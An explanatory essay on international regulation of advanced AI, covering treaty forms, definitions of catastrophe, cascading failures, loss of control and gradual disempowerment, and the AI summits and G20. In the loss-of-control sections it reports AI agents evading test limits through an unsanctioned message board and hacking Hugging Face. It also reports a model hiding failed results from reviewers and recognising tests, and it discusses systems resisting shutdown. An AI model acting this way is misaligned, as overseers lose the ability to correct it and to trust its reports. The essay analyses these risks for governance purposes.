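# International regulation to keep disruption from advanced AI from becoming catastrophic

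## Background: advanced AI and the forms international rules can take

International regulation of advanced AI consists of the agreements, shared standards and institutions through which governments try to limit dangers that no country can limit alone. AI can cause disruption, such as job losses or unsettled markets, from which a society recovers while its institutions keep working. It can also cause catastrophic breakdown, which is harm so large, fast or lasting that those institutions fail. Most proposals for international rules address catastrophic breakdown. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and excluded labour-market damage and global inequality because the proposed agreements do not directly apply to them. By then governments had launched initiatives, but many relied on voluntary commitments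 or loosely worded principles.

### Frontier models, compute and chips

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering medical questions and drafting contracts. Developers train such a model with a program that works through trillions of words of text and other data, predicts what comes next, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters after each error. Parameters are the billions or trillions of numbers that determine the model's output. Later rounds of training reward the model for completing tasks. The finished model is a very large file of parameters, also called weights.

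Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this process takes. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. For language models, engineers estimate the main phase of training with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 500 billion parameters that learns from 30 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Lawmakers like this number because more training compute has tended to produce more capable models, and because a developer knows it before the model exists. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But the link between compute and ability is only an observed regularity, and any fixed threshold goes out of date because, as Scholefield and colleagues point out, better algorithms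 keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability.

AI chips are the specialised processors that do the arithmetic. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. Its H100, the leading chip of 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 30,000 of them a little over three months. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $900 million, not counting the building, electricity and failed experiments. Newer chips are faster, but developers have mostly used the extra speed for bigger runs.

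Even well-funded developers depend on a very narrow supply chain for chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China. As a result, a handful of American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead the field, with Chinese developers close behind. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored at 55, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Kimi. This concentration makes regulation more feasible, because an agreement between the United States and China, with help from the countries that make the chips,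 would cover nearly all frontier training as of 2026. An agreement that left out either country would miss much of the training it was meant to cover.

### Where AI stood in December 2026

By December 2026 the strongest models worked as agents, carrying out tasks over many hours and writing and running their own programs. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the newest of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reported that the US government and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to new encryption standards, after Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. AI was also doing a growing share of the work of building AI. In September, Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported Anthropic's figure for the share of its research and development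 that its model Claude "leads". If this trend goes far enough, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors with little or no human involvement. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A month earlier, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some components were being automated. Humans were still involved in the work.

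These two assessments conflict less than they seem to, since they are based on different companies. The forecast relies mainly on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making progress there 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model. So either something changed quickly at Anthropic or the estimate is off, and METR's range is wide enough to allow for either. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and acknowledged possible modelling errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn their main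 conclusions.

On 29 November the head of Google's AI laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, not AI that does the work alone. Observers still disagree about what such assistance leads to. At a workshop summarised in *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, some saw it as a path to full automation and a loss of human control, and others as a mundane extension of existing software. Better data would help, and in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* Anthropic proposed that labs publish how much of their research AI performs. It also said it planned to let outside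 evaluators monitor its own figures.

The pace of AI progress matters to regulators because treaties are slow. Negotiators at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, spent about two years on the first binding treaty on AI, and ratification takes further time. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, a similar treaty would come too late even if negotiations began in December 2026. If progress stays at its earlier pace, there may be time to negotiate one, but probably not for a second attempt.

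### Why national law leaves a gap

The encryption case shows the simplest difficulty, which is that a country can regulate every developer on its soil and still be exposed to developers elsewhere. Two American companies, testing models on their own premises, found weaknesses in algorithms used worldwide. They told the US government first, withheld their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. But nothing in French or Indian law could have required them to warn anyone or to withhold the methods.

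Developers can also move abroad. The start-up behind the AI agent Manus began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Data centres cannot move, but a company can rent one in another country and its researchers can relocate. It is hard to say how many frontier developers would move to escape a safety law, since few countries offer the chips and electricity they need. Smaller developers could move more easily.

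Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Moonshot, for example, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November 2026, as it had promised. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary consumer drive. Anyone who has the file can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A government can ban the model at home and punish people for using it, but no government, including the one in the model's country of origin, can recall copies that have already been downloaded. Rules on open-weight models therefore have little effect unless they apply before release.

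Competition between states is harder to control through legislation. A government that slows its own developers puts itself at an immediate disadvantage and may fall behind a rival, so each has a reason to neglect safety even when both would prefer that neither did. Scholefield and colleagues give this as one reason to favor international agreements over domestic rules. Another is that checking compliance will probably require cooperation across the global chip supply chain. More than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies have also signed a statement calling for an international effort to develop the tools to manage the speed of AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*.

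National law can still affect AI development abroad, and some governments rely on this. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) treat this as a rival strategy to building new institutions. A country or bloc with a large market can set rules for everyone who wants to sell there, and a country at a chokepoint in the chip supply chain can use export controls. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, and American export controls affect what Chinese developers can train. A strict American statute would probably cover more frontier development than a treaty that the United States stayed out of. But market rules do little to constrain a company that does not need the market, or a model that its developer keeps in-house for research, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen. Export controls can slow a rival down, but they do not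 commit it to following any rules.

### Who is bound, and from when

Soft law is the quickest form to make. It consists of declarations, principles and standards that states endorse without legal obligation, and it takes effect when governments adopt it, usually at a summit or by a vote. Examples include the OECD's AI Principles (2019), UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for developers (2023). The wording of soft law can still enter binding law, as in the EU's AI Act, which defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD. Maas and Villalobos add that soft law can serve as a stopgap while talks on a binding regime stall.

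A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Signing is normally a first step and obliges a state not to undermine the treaty's purpose. The state takes on full duties only once it has ratified the treaty, which means formally consenting under its own constitution, and the treaty has entered into force under its own terms. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, which helps to explain the American drift towards non-binding agreements that Maas and Villalobos describe. A treaty on AI would ordinarily reach companies such as Anthropic or Moonshot only through the laws that their governments pass to carry it out.

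Framework conventions are treaties that set aims and procedures and leave detailed duties to later agreements called protocols. Each protocol needs its own ratifications, so a state can join the convention and refuse the protocols. This makes joining easier, but the convention itself may constrain its members very little. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, enters into force about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council. It then binds only those that have ratified it.

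A treaty with specific duties puts the numbers, bans and inspections in the text itself. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would set a compute threshold, require audits of models and security above it, and let a network of national AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The terms for entry into force matter more here than in a framework convention. If the treaty needed only a few ratifications, a few cautious states could bind themselves while the main developers carried on. Requiring every important state to ratify avoids that but gives each one a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 states that must all ratify, and it has never entered into force because some of them have not.

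International organisations do continuing work such as reviewing evidence, running inspections or convening governments. Maas and Villalobos apply the term broadly. The World Health Organization has a founding treaty, ratified by its member states, that defines what it may require of them. A treaty secretariat mainly helps states carry out one agreement. The G7 and G20 have no founding treaty, and their decisions are not legally binding. States can also vote to create a new body inside an existing organisation without any ratification, as the UN General Assembly did in 2025 when it set up a scientific panel on AI. Bodies created this way have less power, so such a panel can publish findings but cannot enter a data centre.

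The main instruments differ in what they should prevent and in how far governments had taken them.

| Instrument | What it should prevent | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and other soft law | Development without any shared standards | Existed; Britain had proposed a further one, the "Manchester Compact" |
| Framework convention | Having no legal base for later, stricter duties | Existed at the Council of Europe; only proposed worldwide |
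| Red lines (outright bans on certain AI capabilities or uses) | Dangers that no safeguard makes acceptable | Only proposed worldwide; EU law banned some uses |
| Compute cap (legal limit on a model's training compute) | Models that nobody can control | Only proposed |
| Verification of limits on training | Secret breaches of an agreement | Only proposed |
| Scientific panel | Governments disputing the basic facts | Existed at the UN |
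| Inspectorate or joint laboratory | Unsafe projects and racing between states | Only proposed |
| Incident channel (agreed line for warning other governments) | An accident spreading, or passing for an attack | Proposed as a worldwide system; the US–China dialogue was one possible forum |
| Incentives and penalties | States staying out, or joining and cheating | National chip export controls existed; penalties under an AI treaty only proposed |
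| Shared protection against shocks | A failure in one country bringing down others | General crisis lending existed at the IMF; AI-specific schemes only proposed |

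## How disruption turns into catastrophic breakdown

The stronger instruments in the table above are costly, and governments have reason to reserve them for harm that societies could not repair on their own. It is hard to say where such harm begins. The thresholds in current definitions of catastrophe range from about 50 deaths or serious injuries to a tenth of humanity. Most definitions measure the size of the damage, not whether anyone could still repair it.

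### Definitions and thresholds

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, sets the lowest threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025).

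In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts about catastrophic outcomes from AI. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), they counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm, such as civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

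EU law sets no minimum amount of harm for a risk to count as systemic. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that companies build on those models. The only numerical threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and it measures the computation used in training rather than potential harm. The Act's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the criteria the Code's drafters used to choose them, including high speed, cascading effects and harm that is difficult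 or impossible to reverse.

At the top of the range, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" only for risks that affect roughly 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people. It assumes that humanity eventually recovers from a catastrophe, and calls a risk existential if humanity would not recover.

A few invented events show how far these definitions diverge.

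| Event | SB 53 | Expert survey | EU "systemic risk" | Catastrophic breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unsupervised AI agent carries out a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property, with no casualties | Yes | No | Probably | No |
| Companies replace staff with AI, and households lose $300 billion in income over two years | No | Yes | Doubtful | Not while welfare, courts and elections still work |
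| Terrorists use a frontier model to design a pathogen that kills 5 million people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether health services and governments keep working |
| A government uses AI surveillance to make its own removal impossible | No | Probably | Doubtful | Yes |

SB 53 covers the cyberattack, although its $2 billion in damage is only 2% of the survey's financial threshold. SB 53 does not cover the lost income, which is three times that threshold, because the loss is not property damage and no single incident caused it.

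Death tolls and financial losses are poor guides to whether a society has broken down. A $100 billion loss is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output, and Hurricane Katrina alone caused more damage than that. Covid-19 killed at least 7 million people and cost trillions of dollars, but in most countries hospitals, parliaments and central banks kept working. Rule through AI surveillance might kill far fewer people than Covid-19 did but be impossible to reverse.

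A low threshold is still reasonable when a false alarm does little harm. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, so a false alarm creates only some extra paperwork. If a treaty let states halt a training run in another country, a false alarm could cost billions and perhaps wreck the treaty, so the threshold would have to be much higher.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, criticize the EU's definition for a different reason. They argue that because the AI Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, it may miss a modest model that runs inside critical infrastructure and cover a huge one that hardly anybody uses. Economists developed the idea of systemic risk to describe financial crises, and a standard definition cited in the paper is "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns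 in individual parts". A small bank can start such a crisis if enough other banks have lent to it. They prefer the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies its strictest duties to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their criticism is convincing for cascading failures but weaker for loss of control, where one model's abilities may matter more than how many people use it.

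### What the expert survey can show

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasoning, and revise their ratings. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and worked in industry, universities, government and civil society. Over three rounds in late 2025, they rated 24 kinds of risk for the next five years under two scenarios. One assumed that current trends continue without further intervention, and the other assumed that people take reasonable, cost-effective precautions.

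IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without further intervention. With precautions, all 24 stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The experts agreed much less on priorities. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, but only 26.8% of the panel put them among their top three concerns.

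The researchers warned against adding these figures up because the categories overlap. The experts' answers are compatible with the 18 risks being independent or with all 18 describing the same event. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) in the first case and 10% in the second.

Neil Thompson, director of the research group MIT FutureTech, said that risks at this level would be considered intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. He is right, but risk estimates in those industries rest on better evidence. Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident partly from decades of records on pumps and valves. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, and although three rounds of discussion can clear up misunderstandings, they can't provide the missing records.

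The absolute figures may well be too high, because the panel was made up of AI risk specialists, who are more likely than most people to think AI is dangerous. In an earlier forecasting tournament, AI specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%, while generalists with strong forecasting records put it at about 0.4%. Unemployment or environmental damage could also cost $100 billion without any collapse, which may be why both stayed on the list after precautions. On the other hand, the panel answered before AI progress sped up in 2026.

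The comparison between the two scenarios is more informative than the absolute figures because the same people, with the same biases, rated both. They thought reasonable precautions would bring 13 of the 18 risks below 10%, but were less hopeful about weapons, dangerous capabilities and concentrated power. This suggests that these need more than ordinary regulation.

### Telling the two apart

Four factors distinguish disruption from breakdown better than a death toll does: whether people can reverse the harm, how fast it unfolds compared with how fast institutions can respond, how many sectors it hits at once, and whether the means of correcting it survive.

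Deaths cannot be reversed, so reversibility here means a society's ability to rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats a disaster as recoverable if people survive, keep or can restore enough of civilisation's capacity, and still have a meaningful say in their future. The rebuilt society does not need to have the same institutions or technologies as before.

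On speed, Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, called the pace of AI relative to governments "the thing that keeps me up at night" in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sienicki and Sienicki write the problem as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI(t) stands for what AI systems can do at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined ability of developers, governments and others to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The two have no common unit, so nobody can calculate G. The formula still helps readers avoid judging safety only by whether the gap is widening, because a widening gap may be safe for a while if control began with a large margin, and a constant gap may already be too wide.

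Even an ordinary software fault can spread widely in little more than an hour. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update and withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then it had reached about 8.5 million Windows computers, which crashed, disrupting airlines, banks and hospitals. A British bill will require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Such a report would help with repairs but could easily come too late to prevent the initial damage.

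The spread of disruption across sectors matters because repairing a failed sector requires money and services from those that still work. Engineers need phones and fuel to restore a power grid, and somebody has to be able to pay them. If power, telecommunications and banking fail together, the failure of each delays repairs to the others.

The most important of the four is the survival of the means of correction, which include courts, elections, a free press, engineers who understand the systems, and the practical ability to switch an AI system off. A society that still has them can recover from enormous losses, but without them even a rich and peaceful society may be unable to change course.

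By these tests, the cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026 was a disruption. It forced services offline but hit only one department. The Prime Minister's Office thought the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. Within days, the government had ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences, and members of parliament were questioning the prime minister about the attack.

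### Cascading infrastructure failure

This route begins when hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on the same few AI models. Hacker and colleagues warn of a "monoculture", in which one model underlies hundreds of applications and a single flaw disrupts them all at once. Separate models can also fail in the same way if their developers trained them on similar data. Then a bad update, an attack or an unusual situation exposes the shared flaw. Failures spread to organisations that never used the model, as when a payment outage halts fuel deliveries and backup generators run dry.

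Disruption becomes a breakdown when it keeps people from making repairs. Most power stations need outside electricity to restart, and many phone masts have batteries for only a few hours, so in a long blackout engineers can lose the phone service they need to coordinate. Chin, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, notes that small failures in tightly coupled systems can combine into a catastrophe even when each part appears to work as intended.

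A simple model shows how much depends on the strength of the connections. Suppose that each failure causes R further failures on average. One initial failure then causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

Suppose that four organisations depend on each one that fails, and that each of the four has a 20% chance of failing as a result. R, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes, is then 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and one initial failure leads on average to 5 in total, including the first. If the chance rises to just under 24%, a change a manager would hardly notice, R becomes 0.95 and the expected total quadruples to 20. At 25%, R is 1 and the expected total grows without limit.

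Cascades also vary widely in size around the average. If the number of further failures that each failure directly causes varies randomly, following a Poisson distribution, then at R = 0.95 about 39% of initial failures cause no others, while a few lead to hundreds. The standard deviation of the total number of failures is 87, more than four times the mean. A long run of minor incidents is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

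The model assumes an unlimited number of parts, but real systems have a finite number, so a cascade eventually stops even when R is above 1. The model also ignores time and repairs, although a cascade that takes weeks gives people time to disconnect systems and lower R. It counts the failure of a bakery the same as the failure of a power grid. It keeps R constant, though R might rise as reserves run out. It also starts with a single failure, whereas a flaw in a widely used AI model could start many. At R = 0.8, a hundred simultaneous failures would lead to about 500 in total. There is no good estimate of R for infrastructure that depends on AI, so the model cannot predict how likely a breakdown is.

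There is better evidence on how often cascades might start. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports Prime Minister Andy Burnham as saying that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The National Cyber Security Centre has advised the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. More attacks mean more initial failures, but these may not spread. Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their electricity in April 2025 and had restored almost all of it by the next morning. They relied partly on power from France and Morocco, whose own grids were still running.

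### Loss of control

In Stix and colleagues' account, this route begins with a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough capability, resources and permissions to escape human control if something went wrong. Companies and governments could create this state themselves by giving useful systems more and more to do. Either a malfunction or misalignment, where a system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, could then act as a catalyst. The harm would grow only if people failed to notice in time or failed to contain it. Because malfunctions could still happen if researchers solved misalignment, Stix and colleagues think it highly unlikely that society would never face a threat of this kind.

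Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control by severity and persistence. A deviation causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction. The boundaries are rough. The researchers drew them from 12 scenarios in the literature and used economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence, which are different things.

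AI agents have already got past their limits and harmed an outsider at least once. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents evaded the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data sets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee of Britain's House of Commons, wrote to the government to ask whether voluntary commitments by companies were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Onwurah reported no lasting damage, which would make the incident a deviation.

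Official definitions differ on whether loss of control has to be permanent. Stix and colleagues found that the EU's Code of Practice does not require this, while the International AI Safety Report, a review by scientists from many countries, describes it as a situation with no clear path to regaining control. Two governments that promised to warn each other about loss of control could therefore have different events in mind.

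A sudden and permanent loss of human control would be what Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls a decisive catastrophe. The usual argument for expecting one is that a system can pursue almost any goal better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so a capable system might resist its operators even if its goal is harmless. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that this could happen but deny that every capable AI must behave this way, since much depends on the system and its constraints. Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's Security Service, said in October 2025 that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" but that agencies should be thinking about autonomous systems that evade human control (House of Lords Library).

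### Several harms that reinforce one another

The philosopher Adam Bales has proposed a polycrisis model, in which AI causes several harms that interact and together do far more damage than they would separately. In Kasirzadeh's similar accumulative type of catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's resilience until some trigger, possibly a modest one, causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

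Suppose that AI displaces many office workers, so that tax revenue falls while more people claim benefits. A cyberattack takes the benefits agency offline, as in Britain, but for months. People use fabricated videos to accuse ministers of stealing the money, and journalists cannot debunk the videos fast enough. Then an ordinary recession begins. The government has less money and public trust than in the last recession, and parliament rejects the emergency measures that worked then. Countries have survived each of these problems separately, but the combination is more dangerous because each problem uses up the money, trust or attention needed to deal with the next.

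Chin calls knock-on harms "second-order effects" and says that risk research often neglects them. They are also hard to regulate, because they can occur even if no single model is dangerous. Rules for frontier developers, including compute caps, would do little about a sequence of events that ordinary models could set off.

Such stories are easy to invent and hard to test. If each of five steps had an even chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would occur about 3% of the time. Defenders of the model can reply that many sequences are possible and that one crisis makes the next more likely. But crises also lead to reforms, as when governments made banks hold more capital after 2008. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how quickly the shocks arrive. Kasirzadeh does not estimate where the critical threshold lies, so the model is better used as a reason to measure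 resilience than as a forecast.

### Gradual loss of human influence

Humans might also lose influence without any collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can take over most of these roles, people lose some of the leverage that made institutions attend to them.

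Breakdown could start with sensible decisions. A company lets AI systems handle purchasing because they are cheaper and faster, and its competitors have to follow. Workers can then no longer stop production by striking. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less need to please its voters, and those companies can use their wealth to lobby for rules that favour more automation. Eventually few people have the knowledge or legal power to take decisions back from the AI systems. All this could happen without any AI system rebelling, and while incomes rise.

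This change is slow and need not kill anyone, so most of the usual warning signs would be missing. Sienicki and Sienicki put the dividing line where people no longer have any realistic way to restore human influence. Delegating tasks to AI systems does not cross it as long as people keep the right to decide, can replace the systems, and have institutions that can change the arrangement.

This last condition is also the best reason for doubt. Voters can see automation happening and demand limits on it, and Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth. But competition between states works against such limits, so gradual loss of influence is partly an international problem, though few of the proposed agreements address it.

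### Whether the barriers will hold

On 29 November 2026 the directors of the AI Security Institute, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned the prime minister about recursive self-improvement in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports their statement that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Recursive self-improvement could accelerate progress while people become less able to monitor the systems. The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

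The institute had evidence from its own tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Faisal also describes. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts itself, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it also had the chain of thought (a model's written-out reasoning). In 85% of runs it suspected it was being tested. That is a serious problem for safety testing, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

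The letter is good evidence that two safeguards, alignment and testing, are weak, but it contains much less about what would happen after they failed. Sienicki and Sienicki list four further barriers: containment, governance, emergency intervention, and preservation or recovery. They insist that each step towards a permanent catastrophe needs its own evidence, because proof that AI can cause severe harm does not show that every later barrier would fail.

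Some researchers conclude that breakdown is unlikely. In the best-known version of this view, the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly through high-stakes work because organisations and regulators demand reliability first, which leaves time to correct mistakes. History gives this view some support. Grey and Segerie point out that Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed a third of its people, and they note an argument that a collapse without recovery is possible but extremely improbable.

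How much protection the barriers give depends mostly on whether they would fail together. Suppose there are six and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all six fail once in a million cases. Now suppose that one time in ten there is an intense race between companies or states, in which each barrier has a 50% chance of failing. The chance that all six fail rises to about 1 in 640. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is realistic. A race can lead a developer to shorten its tests, a regulator to grant exemptions and a government to keep an accident secret, all at the same time. Adding a seventh barrier that also fails half the time during a race would only halve the risk. Making such races half as common would reduce the risk by the same amount, but governments can hardly do that without cooperating.

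## Declarations and framework conventions

Governments usually begin to cooperate on a new danger by making general promises, because they can agree that the danger exists well before they agree on who has to give something up. They are supposed to endorse shared principles first, then meet regularly to compare progress, and eventually negotiate protocols with specific duties. The climate convention is the usual model for this process, and its history shows that the last step can take a long time.

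### What it took to get from Rio to Kyoto

Countries negotiated the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change between February 1991 and May 1992, finishing in time for the Earth Summit in Rio. Its members agreed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate and to report their emissions, but accepted no binding limits. They set up a Conference of the Parties, which has met almost every year since 1995. Nearly every country joined, including the United States, whose Senate approved the convention within months.

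At the first conference, in Berlin, governments conceded that their existing promises were inadequate and gave themselves until 1997 to write a protocol. The protocol they agreed in Kyoto that year set numerical targets for rich countries but none for developing ones, such as China. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any such deal, and the United States never ratified it. To enter into force, the protocol needed ratification by industrialised countries that produced at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. Without the United States, which accounted for about 36%, it could not reach that threshold until Russia ratified it in late 2004.

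The protocol took effect in February 2005, almost 13 years after governments adopted the convention. The world's carbon dioxide emissions rose by roughly 30% in that time. On the same schedule, an AI convention adopted in November 2027 would lead to a protocol in mid-2033 and binding duties in August 2040.

Climate may be an unusually slow case, since cutting emissions affects the whole economy. Negotiators on the ozone layer went from a convention to a protocol in only about two and a half years. Regulating frontier AI would likewise require only a few companies to change what they do, but governments see AI as a source of military power, which they never thought of refrigerants.

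### The AI summits and the G20

In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England acknowledging that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included the United States and China. Supporters of such declarations hope that firmer commitments will follow, as they did six months later in Seoul, when governments promised to work on common thresholds for severe risks and launched a network of national AI safety institutes.

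At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, governments agreed on no thresholds, and Britain and the United States declined to sign the final statement for almost opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance objected to foreign governments tightening the rules on American technology companies, saying that "America cannot and will not accept that" (ITPro, *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*). The British government said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and neglected harder questions of national security (Bos, *Britain, US Decline To Sign AI Accord Over 'Global Governance' Worries*). A summit in New Delhi in February 2026 dealt mainly with development and wider access to AI.

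The AI summits drifted partly because each host chose its own agenda. The climate conferences have a secretariat and a treaty that keeps them on the same subject whichever country presides. The AI summits had neither, so France and India were free to drop what Britain and South Korea had started.

The G20, whose members include the United States, China and the EU, has moved further from common rules. At Johannesburg in November 2025, its leaders adopted a declaration that treated AI mainly as a tool for development. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* notes that the United States, which next took over the G20 presidency, was not part of the declaration. Before the innovation ministers met in September 2026, The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* observed that a country with most of the leading developers has less to gain from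 international oversight than countries with none.

The G20 (2026) ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and issued a statement on 2 September calling on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing international discussions. They endorsed the Carolina Principles, under which governments apply their existing rules for each sector and write new ones only for problems that those cannot handle. They also affirmed that consumers would decide through free competition which AI models best meet their needs. The statement covers skills, copyright, supply chains and public services, but not loss of control or any other danger specific to frontier models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the meeting that authorities should regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave theoretical harm alone, according to TechRepublic's *G20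 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. That advice is sensible for harms that a society can repair afterwards, but it works badly for a catastrophic breakdown, because there may be no working regulator left once the harm has occurred.

The ministers left one opening for common safety tests by encouraging members to "advance measurement science for AI", since a government could present the tests as measurement science.

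### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention is the only existing international text that creates binding duties. Each party must keep the design and use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. When a system significantly affects people's rights, the party must give them enough information to challenge the result and, where appropriate, tell them they are dealing with a machine. It must also have a procedure for identifying and reducing risks, and report on its progress to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining.

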